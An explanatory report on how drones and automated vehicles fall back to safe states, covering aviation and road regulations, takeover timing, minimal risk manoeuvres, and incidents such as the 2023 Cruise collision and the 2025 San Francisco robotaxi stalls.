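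A rough estimate of the risk to people on the ground is:

casualties per hour = rate of terminations × area hit × people per unit area

With the same aircraft and the same fallback, the risk to people on the ground depends on how many live below. Suppose the aircraft terminates its flight once in 1,000 hours and endangers everyone in an area of 500 square metres. Over farmland with 2 people per square kilometre, that means one casualty per million hours. Over a city with 4,000 people per square kilometre, it means one per 500 hours.

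The flight plan therefore has to keep the aircraft away from villages by more than the distance it can travel on the way down. An aircraft flying at 200 km/h at a height of 150 metres lands about 300 metres further on if it falls. Under a parachute that sinks at 7 metres per second, a wind of 10 metres per second carries it about 210 metres. If it glides eight metres for each metre of height it loses, it can cover 1.2 kilometres in any direction, so a termination that leaves it gliding needs the widest margin. A parachute also cuts the impact energy to roughly a twentieth of the aircraft's kinetic energy in level flight.

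Termination requires much less information than landing. The monitor only has to establish that the aircraft is still over empty ground, so a simple position check can guard a very complicated autopilot. If satellite navigation fails, the aircraft should come down before the uncertainty in its position exceeds the remaining margin. With the inertial error of 0.05 metres per second squared from the earlier taxiing example, that uncertainty reaches 90 metres after one minute.

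Each false alarm destroys an aircraft, so a designer would normally try a gentler response first, such as turning back or circling, and terminate the flight only if that fails. The concept also depends on the ground being as empty as the map shows. A harvest crew or a festival can bring hundreds of people to a field that is empty the rest of the year.

European rules allow for this kind of argument. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that in EASA's "specific" category of drone operations, the requirements on a drone's development, maintenance and operation scale with the risk of the individual mission. Run-time assurance can enforce the limits the risk assessment relies on, such as the area, height, speed and duration of the flight. The monitor can do this by observing the aircraft as a whole, without inspecting the learned component.

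### What EASA and the FAA ask of learned components

Passenger aircraft cannot use that argument, so their learned components need a different kind of approval. In 2021, as He and Schumann describe, EASA published guidance for the lowest of its levels, which covers systems that assist a person. The applicant has to record the range of conditions that the training data cover, measure the network's performance on separate test data, and give quantified guarantees of how well the network will handle new inputs. The applicant must then judge whether this evidence is sufficient. If it is not, a further objective is to mitigate the safety risk, for example with a monitor and a fallback.

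In this scheme, run-time assurance fills gaps in the evidence about the network, but the developer must still collect that evidence. Brat and Pai at NASA take a similar position. The industry standard F3269 is more ambitious. Cofer quotes its goal as persuading the FAA that, with an approved monitor and architecture, developers can keep changing the learned function without recertifying the aircraft.

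In 2024 EASA extended its guidance to systems that share tasks with a person, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on turning the guidance into formal specifications. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance favours starting with lower-risk uses and separates components that engineers train and then freeze from those that keep learning in service. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, so it does not grant what was hoped for in F3269.

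For a frozen network, the practical dispute is over what happens after retraining. Under F3269's approach, the safety case rests on the monitor and the fallback, so a new version of the network could go into service with the same ones. Under EASA's 2021 objectives, the developer would have to show again that the new version performs well on test data. EASA's approach is slower, but the results of Terrosi and colleagues support it wherever the safety case relies on measured coverage.

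## How road vehicles respond

When an automated car can no longer drive safely, either a human driver takes over or the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition. The level of automation determines which of these the designer may rely on. SAE International, an engineers' standards body, defines the levels in its document J3016. At Levels 1 and 2, the car helps with steering or speed while the driver watches the road, so the driver is always the fallback. At Level 3, the car does all the driving within its operating domain, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 car has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, and a Level 5 car has to do so on any road.

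A Level 3 car still needs its own minimal risk manoeuvre, because the driver may not respond. ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), describes these manoeuvres for Levels 3 to 5. It gives three examples of events that can start one: part of the car or its driving system fails, the car is about to leave its operating domain, or the Level 3 driver ignores a request to take over.

### The takeover sequence in UN Regulation 157

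UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways and similar roads. When it took effect in January 2021, it limited these systems to 60 km/h, which made them useful mainly in traffic jams. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow speeds of up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes. The takeover runs as follows:

1. The car requests a takeover. If it can foresee the reason, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop first if the driver never responds. Otherwise the request must come as soon as the car detects the problem.
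2. Within 4 seconds, the warning must become stronger and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat.
3. The car keeps driving for at least 10 seconds after the request, unless the driver takes over sooner. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre at once.
4. If nobody has taken over, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally within its lane. It aims to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It may brake harder for a moment to rouse the driver, or after a severe failure.

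At 130 km/h, a car that holds its speed travels 361 metres during the ten seconds. Braking at the limit then takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. The car therefore has to make its request at least 524 metres before the end of its operating domain. At 60 km/h, the distance is about 200 metres.

The gentle braking limit protects the traffic behind, and the ten seconds give the driver time to look up and understand the situation. But the ten seconds help only if the car can still drive safely during them, which it usually can when a motorway is about to end but often cannot when a sensor has just failed. A human driver is therefore a much better fallback for events that the car can predict than for those it cannot.

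### How drivers respond

Ten seconds is enough for most drivers but not all. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people take back control of a simulated car at about 110 km/h when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds when the drivers had only been watching the road and about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. Under Regulation 157, the car would have started braking before the slowest drivers took over. The drivers might have been faster in an emergency, so these times are better evidence about planned handovers than sudden ones.

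Drivers can also take over quickly and then drive badly. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!"*, gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with less time decided sooner, but their decisions were generally worse. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A driver who has a hand on the wheel after three seconds may therefore still be unable to steer steadily. These experiments used simulators, where a mistake hurts nobody, and the participants had far less practice with automation than an owner who uses it every day. Practice could make drivers quicker or less attentive.

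The car must also check that the driver is available to respond. Regulation 157 treats a driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, have confirmed the driver's availability within the last 30 seconds. The car must then warn the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must request a takeover. If a driver falls asleep just after the last confirmation, a car travelling at 130 km/h could take 30 + 15 + 10 + 9 = 64 seconds to stop and travel more than two kilometres in that time. This delay is acceptable while the automated system is healthy, because the car is still driving itself, but it is dangerous if something else fails during that minute.

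### The manoeuvre types in ISO 23793-1

ISO describes the aim of a minimal risk manoeuvre as stopping in the safest achievable way, which is often not the quickest. A temporary stop, for example to let heavy rain pass, does not count as such a manoeuvre if the car remains within its operating domain and can still drive. In run-time assurance terms, the design is latched, meaning that once a minimal risk manoeuvre has started, the automated system cannot return to normal driving by itself, though a human may take over.

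The standard divides the manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. It sets detailed requirements only for the two simplest, the straight stop (type 1) and the in-lane stop (type 2). For both, it covers speed, detection, acceleration, sideways control and where the car may come to rest. The table sets out what each kind of movement physically demands of the car:

| Manoeuvre | What the car must control | What it must sense | Where it stops |
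|---|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Braking and stability | Its own motion, and obstacles ahead if possible | Straight ahead, which may be outside the lane on a bend |
| In-lane stop | Braking and steering | The lane's edges and obstacles ahead | In its lane |
| Shoulder stop | Braking, steering and sometimes engine power | Gaps in any lane it must cross, traffic behind, and a clear shoulder | Partly or wholly out of traffic |

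A car that can no longer detect the painted lines can still make an in-lane stop, because ISO's definition of a lane boundary allows the car to infer it from crash barriers, magnetic markers or its position on a digital map. The type of stop may also change during the manoeuvre. For example, a car that starts towards the shoulder can make an in-lane stop instead if another vehicle blocks its path.

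If a failure disables the automated system completely, it cannot carry out any of these manoeuvres, so a separate vehicle function brings the car to a controlled stop in its path. ISO calls this function a failure mitigation strategy. It is the last backup controller in the chain and has to work without the computer that normally chooses the manoeuvre.

ISO leaves out how to detect failures and how to decide when to start a manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible causes. A car could therefore perform every manoeuvre correctly but start it too late.

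### Losing sensors on a motorway

In this example, a Level 4 car is travelling at 30 metres per second in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway. Traffic drives on the right, so the slow lane is to the car's right, with the hard shoulder beyond it. The car loses its sensors one at a time.

The long-range forward sensor fails first, leaving cameras that can reliably detect an obstacle 60 metres ahead. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 75 metres to stop from its current speed, so it is going too fast to stop within the cameras' range. From 25 metres per second it needs 52 metres, which leaves about a third of a second for detection and brake delay. The car slows to that speed and heads for the next exit. It can still drive, so it does not yet need a minimal risk manoeuvre.

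Next, the sensor that watches the slow lane behind the car fails. Its last reading showed 150 metres of empty lane. A vehicle just beyond that distance might be travelling at 40 metres per second and closing at 15. If the car moved in front of it, the other driver would need a gap of about 43 metres to slow to the car's speed: 15 metres for one second of reaction and 28 for braking at 4 metres per second squared. The gap shrinks to 43 metres in just over 7 seconds, and a lane change takes about 5. The car therefore has about 2 seconds to start the lane change relying on the old reading. If it changes lanes, it can use its forward cameras to find a clear stretch of shoulder.

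Two seconds is too little time to work out a plan from scratch, so the car should already have one, like the drone that keeps a landing plan ready in case its vision fails.

If a lorry had been 30 metres behind in the slow lane, the car would have had no such opportunity. It could still follow its own lane and stop there, braking at 4 metres per second squared over 78 metres, but it would then be standing in the middle of a motorway. As long as the forward cameras work, it may be safer to drive on slowly past a bend or the brow of a hill and stop where following drivers can see it from further away.

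Finally, the cameras fail and the car can no longer locate its lane. A straight stop is all that remains. If the road bends with a radius R, a car that travels a distance s straight ahead ends up this far to the side of its original path along the road:

offset ≈ s²/(2R)

On a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, if the car stops in a straight line over 78 metres, it ends up 3 metres to the side of its original path, well into the next lane. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, on a road with enough grip, would halve the stopping distance and reduce the offset to about 0.8 metres. That would probably keep the car in its lane, but would give the driver behind much less time to react. It might be better for the car to brake gently and hold its last steering angle, if the bend continues at the same radius.

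Each failure removes the best remaining option. The car should therefore have moved into the slow lane after the first failure, while it could still detect traffic behind it. A car designed to continue normally until it can no longer drive will often have only the worst manoeuvre left.

### When steering is better than stopping

An obstacle may appear too close for any stop to work. Moving sideways by a distance w, with a sideways acceleration a_y for the first half and the opposite for the second, takes this long:

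t = 2√(w/a_y)

A car takes 1.7 seconds to swerve 3 metres with a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared. At 30 metres per second, it travels 52 metres in that time, while braking to a stop at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres. If an obstacle is 60 metres ahead, the car can steer round it but cannot stop in time. At 15 metres per second, stopping needs 19 metres and the swerve needs 26, so braking is better. With these figures, the two distances are equal at about 21 metres per second (75 km/h).

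Swerving requires information about the space beside the car, so the same sensor failure that prevents a shoulder stop can also rule out a swerve. Swerving also uses tyre grip that would otherwise be available for braking. As first adopted, Regulation 157 allowed an evasive manoeuvre in an emergency only if the car stayed within its lane markings. In most lanes, that permits a shift of about a metre, which might be enough to miss a cyclist at the edge but not a stationary lorry.

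ISO treats collision avoidance and the minimal risk manoeuvre as separate functions that run in parallel, so a car that is already stopping can still react to a pedestrian. Synergistic Simplex, the 2026 design, requests a new path round an obstacle before it brakes. Tandon and colleagues point out that a stop relies on other traffic to adapt. Swerving does too, and it leaves less time to correct a mistake. For a car with damaged sensors, an evasive manoeuvre seems justified only when a collision is almost certain without it.

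### Whether a stop in a live lane counts

Engineers disagree about whether a car stopped in a lane of moving traffic has reached a minimal risk condition. ISO's definition does not specify where the car must be. Under the standard, a car may also break traffic rules to minimise risk, for example by stopping in its lane.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, proposed splitting the term "minimal risk condition" in two. The attainable minimal risk condition is the best state the car can reach given everything that limits it, including faults in the automated driving system. The expected minimal risk condition is the state it should reach given only the limits of the road and the rest of the vehicle, so a fault in the driving system does not change it.

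Smith gives three cases of a Level 4 car that stops in a live lane. In the first, the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic and the car cannot reach the shoulder. In the second, a blizzard or a crash blocks a narrow road for everyone. No driving system could do better in either case, so the stop is both attainable and expected. In the third, the car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check its path to the shoulder. Stopping in the lane may then be the best it can do, but the driving system has still failed to meet the expectation, because a working system could have reached the shoulder.

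The strongest case for accepting a stop in lane rests on what the car knows when it has to decide. Suppose the motorway car cannot see behind and needs 50 metres of the slow lane to be free before it moves over. If that lane carries 10 vehicles per kilometre at random spacing, the chance that at least one is in the way is 39 per cent. A designer who required the car to leave its lane regardless would send it into traffic it cannot see. At night, with one vehicle per kilometre, the chance falls to about 5 per cent, and moving over might be safer than standing in the lane in the dark. J3016 accordingly lets a minimal risk condition vary with the failure, the operating domain and the conditions at the time.

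Smith agrees that the damaged car should do whatever reduces the risk most, but he objects to how the definition would judge what the car did afterwards. If the minimal risk condition is whatever a car can reach, every car that stops will have reached it, including one designed so that it can only stop in its lane. Such a car would qualify as Level 4, although people have long used this behaviour as the standard example of Level 3. A manufacturer could also meet the definition more easily by leaving out a backup power supply.

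He acknowledges that his proposal is difficult to apply in practice because engineers have to decide where the driving system ends and the vehicle begins. A brake actuator could belong to either, particularly in a car designed without a driver's seat. Its failure excuses a stop in the lane if it is part of the vehicle, but not if it is part of the driving system.

Both meanings are useful. The car's computer has to choose among the manoeuvres that are still possible, so it needs the attainable condition. Anyone judging the design needs the expected condition, because otherwise a design with too little redundancy would pass on the grounds that the car reached the best condition still attainable.

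### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in two parallel texts. UN Regulation 185 (considered as document 2026/137) lets countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (from document 2026/139) is for countries to write into their own law, including countries like the United States where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

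Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of it on 30 July 2026, and it will take effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. The European Union already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles, adopted in 2022.

The new rules require a driving system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report on performance in service. Vehicles must record safety-relevant data. According to the working group's co-chair, cited in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the rules rely more on these processes than on strict pass-or-fail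 tests.

The rules keep the two routes by separating automated features into ADSF-1, which has a fallback user who can take over, and ADSF-2, which does not. The draft required the car to assess continuously whether the fallback user was "awake" and "correctly seated". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, supported the principle but wanted clearer definitions of both terms. It also pointed out that monitoring systems work less well in some lighting and when the user wears glasses.

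Where ISO and SAE write "minimal risk condition", the UN texts use "mitigated risk condition", which implies only that the risk is lower than before. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that late amendments to one of the technical regulation's annexes also replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" and set a deceleration threshold of 4 metres per second squared. Regulation 157 uses the same figure.

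The rules specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how or where. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises guidance drafted to accompany them, under which the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and possibly its hazard lights. It could stop, for example, in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. A car can therefore satisfy the UN rules by stopping in a live lane, which is closer to Smith's attainable condition than to his expected one.

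In April 2026, SAE argued that cars must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving their operating domain, whether or not they have a fallback user, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). But SAE also pointed out that the rules do not define an "unsafe stop location", and that manufacturers do not have to report a stop just because it was in one (GlobalAutoRegs lists this as a separate proposal). Regulators could then receive reports of cars that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not of cars that reached one in the fast lane and happened to avoid a collision.

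The recording rules may leave a similar gap. The technical regulation requires images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after a recorded event. Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h issues a takeover request, gets no response, and comes to rest 19 seconds later, just as another vehicle hits it. Images from around the collision would not show the road at the time of the request, so investigators would have to rely on other recorded data to judge whether the car could have chosen a better place to stop.

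The takeover procedure is also unfinished. In September and October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted a series of amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises. They want the car to fall back to a mitigated risk condition if there is too little time for a safe handover, or if the user is still not suitably engaged when the time runs out. They would also require the following:

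- The warning grows stronger if the user does not re-engage as expected, and includes a signal the user can feel when an immediate response is necessary.
- The user is in a physical position to operate the controls, looks at the relevant parts of the road, and has responded appropriately to the handover.
- The car suspends any entertainment that it allowed only because it was driving itself.
- The car gives up control gradually as the user takes over, and may increase its own control again if the vehicle responds unsafely.

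These proposals fit the experimental evidence well. A gradual handover in particular addresses the unsteady steering that Merat and colleagues found. It also creates a new risk, because the car and the driver share the steering for several seconds and may steer in different directions.

In the same round of talks, the United Kingdom listed open questions about the mitigated risk condition, including how to define it, how to assess its risks, and what the car must do after reaching it. It also raised the case of a car that expects help from a remote operator and does not get it. Canada proposed requiring a car to select a suitable mitigated risk condition as well as attempt to reach one. The manufacturer would then also have to justify the choice of stopping place. A new working group was due to start work on the amendments in The Hague on 7 December 2026, with draft proposals due by January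 2029.

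## When a stopped vehicle creates a new danger

The UN rules let a car stop in a live lane, so safety also depends on what happens after it stops. In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi stopped after a collision, then moved again to get out of traffic and dragged a pedestrian underneath it. In December 2025, many robotaxis in the same city stopped at junctions and waited for advice, and some blocked emergency crews.

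### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. After the collision, the two companies hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with the state's utilities commission. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined its parts into a single timeline. He warns that the report is redacted in places and probably shows Cruise in the best possible light.

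The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a green light, while a pedestrian crossed the far side of the junction against her signal. Times are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing. The car, at 9 km/h, predicts that she will clear its lane and keeps accelerating. |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
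| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h. |
| −2.0 | The car loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently. |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane 6.6 metres ahead. Braking now would avoid her completely. |
| −0.25 | The car commands braking and steering. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 30 km/h, and its software registers a side impact. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
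| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with her underneath. |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest about 6 metres further on. |

The pedestrian survived with severe injuries. The pull-over began a twentieth of a second after the car had stopped, so nobody could have intervened.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software either pulled the car out of traffic after a collision or kept it where it was, depending on who else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. It classified this collision as a side impact and selected a pullover. Exponent found three errors behind that decision, according to Carrier Management (2024): the software misidentified the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her, and the car's own location.

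Pulling over can be sensible after another vehicle clips the side of a car, but this car had a person underneath it. It was already in the safest state it could reach, and any movement would make things worse. The car had some of the information needed to recognise this. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car's response to wheel slip limited the harm, even though the system had not identified the cause of the slip. Without that response, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

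Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The car mistook the collision for a side impact and carried out the manoeuvre that its software prescribed for one. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. He would accept a short blockage after a collision so that remote staff can look before the car moves. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. A ten-second hold would have given them time to see the scene, but they might still not have understood it, since they later described the event as a minor collision.

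Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. Koopman proposes a broader condition, that the system should locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be under the car, before any movement. This seems safer than relying on the system to classify the impact more accurately, because the car would also stay where it was when its sensors had lost track of someone.

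Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles a year could expect between one such collision every two years and five a year. A large fleet would therefore encounter a fault that ordinary road testing would be unlikely to reveal.

### The public record of stopping incidents

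In their June 2026 study, Tandon and colleagues collected incidents from news reports, official documents and a legislative hearing, and sorted them by whether the driving system's perception, planning or control needed improvement. Of the 11 entries in their table, seven involve control, six planning and five perception, with seven entries counted in two categories.

Only six of the 11 entries describe cars that stopped in a bad place or too suddenly. The others include a car driving at night without headlights, cars driving through emergency scenes, and a food-delivery robot that blocked a fire engine. Five entries come from a single hearing in April 2024. Some entries cover many events, such as San Francisco's complaint about repeated stops in front of buses and trams.

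Tandon and colleagues do not explain how they chose the cases. They call the table a small sample and say that inconsistent reporting makes a complete picture impossible. They attribute the extra harm in the Cruise collision to a sudden stop, but Koopman's timeline shows that the car caused it by moving again. The study is evidence that stops can obstruct people in several ways, but it cannot show how often this happens or which cause is most common.

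In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach. They clustered in narrow streets and could not move out of the way. The same problem occurred on a much larger scale two years later.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that some switched on their hazard lights and stopped before a junction, while others stopped in the middle of one.

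Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Waymo told a city hearing that the cars managed the junctions early on but overloaded the remote staff as the evening continued, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The company eventually suspended the service and brought the cars back in stages.

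SFCTA, the county transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is more than the reported size of the fleet. The figure probably counts stops rather than cars, so a car that stopped at three junctions would count three times. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. If most of these stops were at dark signals, there was about one long stop for every four or five signals crossed.

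Shortly after the event, Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggested that the power cut may also have disabled the cars' communications, preventing them from receiving advice, or that the cars may have rejected the advice they received. Axios reported that cellular networks did fail. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog, which is enough to explain long waits, but network failures may also have contributed.

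### Why many stops are worse than one

Suppose each of 1,000 cars spends 1 per cent of its time stopped in traffic. If the causes are independent, about ten cars are stopped at any moment, scattered across the city. If one shared cause stops them all, 1,000 cars are stopped at once for 1 per cent of the time and none are stopped otherwise. The average is the same, but when all the cars stop at once, other drivers may have no way round.

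This difference affects emergency crews most. If a fire engine has to travel 20 blocks and each block has a 0.1 per cent chance of being impassable, the engine meets an obstruction on about 2 per cent of its journeys. If the chance rises to 5 per cent per block, it meets one on 64 per cent. The harm from a needless fallback in the formula for residual risk therefore depends on how many other cars are stopping at the same time.

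A short stop can become a long one if the car has to wait for a remote operator. Tandon and colleagues cite a company with 70 remote operators on duty at a time. Suppose they support 1,000 cars, and each request takes one minute. If a car normally asks for help after an hour of driving, about 16 operators are busy at a time and cars rarely have to wait for one.

During a power cut, the cars might ask after every ten minutes of driving. Answering everyone at once would take about 91 operators. With only 70, a queue forms, and the number of cars that can keep driving is:

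cars driving = cT/s

Here c is the number of operators, T is the driving time between requests, and s is the time each request takes. This gives 70 × 10/1 = 700 cars driving and 300 standing still. Operators are helping 70 of the stopped cars, and the other 230 wait an average of 3.3 minutes. If each car instead asks for help after every five minutes of driving, 650 stand still and the average wait is 8.3 minutes. With the same staff and only 100 cars, about 17 would be standing still at the five-minute interval, each for about a minute.

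The real delays could be worse. Smith points out that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so answering a request may not free the car that sent it. Staff would need to see which car is at the front of a jam and deal with it first, which is impossible in a system that treats every car separately.

### Blocked responders and the Texas rules

During the power cut, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to SFCTA. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and emergency crews moved at least two of them. City dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller waited 53 minutes.

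By August 2023, the city's fire department had already logged about 50 written reports of interference by driverless cars that year, according to City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). Some involved cars that stopped in front of a fire station or on the route to an emergency. Others involved moving cars that entered an incident scene or nearly hit firefighters, so fewer stops would not have prevented every incident.

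In March 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road near a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and obstructed an ambulance crew until responders steered it away. That July, the federal regulator, NHTSA, said it had found a "clear pattern" of interference. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes cars that blocked ambulances, drove into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. The agency's head called this a "functional insufficiency" in a letter quoted by Carrier Management (2026). The term means that a system lacks an ability it needs even though nothing in it has broken. Koopman also applies it to the Cruise collision.

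Texas passed a law on commercial driverless vehicles in 2025, before the Austin shooting. Its requirements took effect on 28 May 2026, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). Operators need a state authorisation and must give the Department of Public Safety a plan for how responders should deal with their vehicles. They must also certify that a vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

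These rules suit vehicles that break down better than vehicles that stop to wait. A robotaxi that pauses at a dark junction for confirmation has not had the kind of failure that the certification describes. According to TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), the department can act against an operator only if a vehicle is operating in a way that could result in serious bodily injury. Blocking an ambulance might meet that test, but blocking a bus for half an hour probably would not. Police keep their separate powers to enforce traffic law.

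Emergency crews in California can mark out an area electronically, and the operator must then get its vehicle out within two minutes, according to FOX 11's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*. The state will also penalise companies whose cars block responders for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon (2026), *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. The two-minute limit is a useful target for a car that can still drive and receive messages. The penalty can deter only the worst delays, because 30 minutes is already far too long for somebody waiting for an ambulance.

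### Weighing obstruction against crashes

The operators have a reasonable case for stopping. A car that is unsure whether a junction is clear may hit somebody if it carries on, while a stationary car usually causes only delay, as most of the stoppages in San Francisco probably did. Waymo also cites more than 100 million miles of driverless travel and a record of improving road safety.

Let p be the chance that carrying on causes a crash, and q the chance that stopping hinders an emergency crew. If we ignore ordinary delays, stopping is better when:

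p × harm of a crash > q × harm of a hindered response

At least three of nearly 1,600 long stoppages hindered emergency services, a rate of at least about 1 in 530. If hindering emergency services were as harmful as a crash, stopping would be better only where carrying on had more than a 1 in 530 chance of causing a crash. If it did a tenth as much harm on average, the threshold would be 1 in 5,300.

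Waymo's account gives no estimate of p. The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that many dark junctions were manageable, but the cars that waited may have faced harder ones. Waymo could test this by simulating what each waiting car would have done without confirmation.

The other available rates are weak evidence. San Francisco's 50 reports are about seven a month, but they depend on firefighters filing them, and there is no matching figure for miles driven. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, the October 2023 collision was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles. A single event in that distance is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 0.9 million miles to one in 200 million.

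A robotaxi's stop should be compared with the best fallback that the operator could reasonably have provided. A car that waits at the kerb avoids the same collision as one that waits in the junction, and obstructs fewer people. Even good evidence that robotaxis crash less than human drivers would therefore not justify every stop.

### Remote assistance

Remote workers can recognise situations that the software cannot, and they usually advise the car without driving it. US Senator Markey questioned seven companies about the practice and accepts that it may be an important safeguard (Markey, 2026). But the companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, so outsiders cannot calculate how many staff a fleet needs in an emergency. The companies' standards for communication delays also varied.

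Waymo responded to the power cut by giving its cars more information about outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Reducing requests works well. In the example with 1,000 cars, doubling the driving time between requests from ten minutes to 20 cuts the number of operators needed from 91 to 48. Increasing the staff from 70 to 84 would still leave a queue. Some of those requests may have been necessary, so Waymo should test whether removing them causes more crashes.

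A car also needs a plan for when its request for help goes unanswered. It could look for a place to pull over before it enters the junction, while it still has a clear path. Operators could suspend new trips once the queue of requests passes a set length, well before staff are overwhelmed. Smith wants companies and local officials to plan together for lost communications and overloaded retrieval crews.

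### Better stopping places and refuge areas

In *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles*, García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues build on a British ranking of stopping places by risk. Designated parking areas have the lowest risk, followed by lay-bys, hard shoulders, soft shoulders, side roads, and bus or cycle lanes. A stop that completely blocks traffic has the highest. The ranking changes with the weather, the traffic and the vehicle's load. The choice of stopping place must also account for the risk of getting there, so a car park two kilometres away is a poor choice for a car that can barely steer.

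One proposal for motorways includes two kinds of refuge. An emergency refuge lane lies beyond the hard shoulder and has room for several vehicles. A safe harbour is a parking area away from the main carriageway, for example on unused land at an interchange. The harbour is better protected than the lane and holds more cars, but a damaged car has to drive further to reach it.

To work out the size of a refuge lane, the researchers had people park three ordinary cars behind a stationary one, ten times per car at each of 10, 20 and 30 km/h. These 90 manoeuvres help to establish how much space a car needs, but they do not show that an automated car with failing sensors could park as accurately. A lane for five cars would also be too small if a software fault or a storm stopped 20 on the same stretch. Refuge lanes would have done little for San Francisco, where the cars were stuck at city junctions.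 There, an operator could map loading bays and wide kerbs in advance and keep the cars from all choosing the same one.

A stopped vehicle may have to move again to reach a refuge, and the Cruise collision shows how dangerous that second movement can be. Kröger and Brettin have a human operator decide, after a check of the vehicle's health, whether it should stay, rejoin traffic or limp to another position. They think automating this decision is technically feasible within limits, but consider outside help essential while such vehicles are being introduced. The check has to cover the space around and under the car as well as the car itself.

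### Access for responders

Emergency crews need a way to move a stopped car without relying on the system that just failed. If the staff who answer a hotline are overloaded, the hotline can fail for the same reason the car stopped. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 responders to deal with its cars, and in Austin a responder steered one away by hand. Moving a car this way doesn't require a remote operator, but it takes responders away from the emergency.

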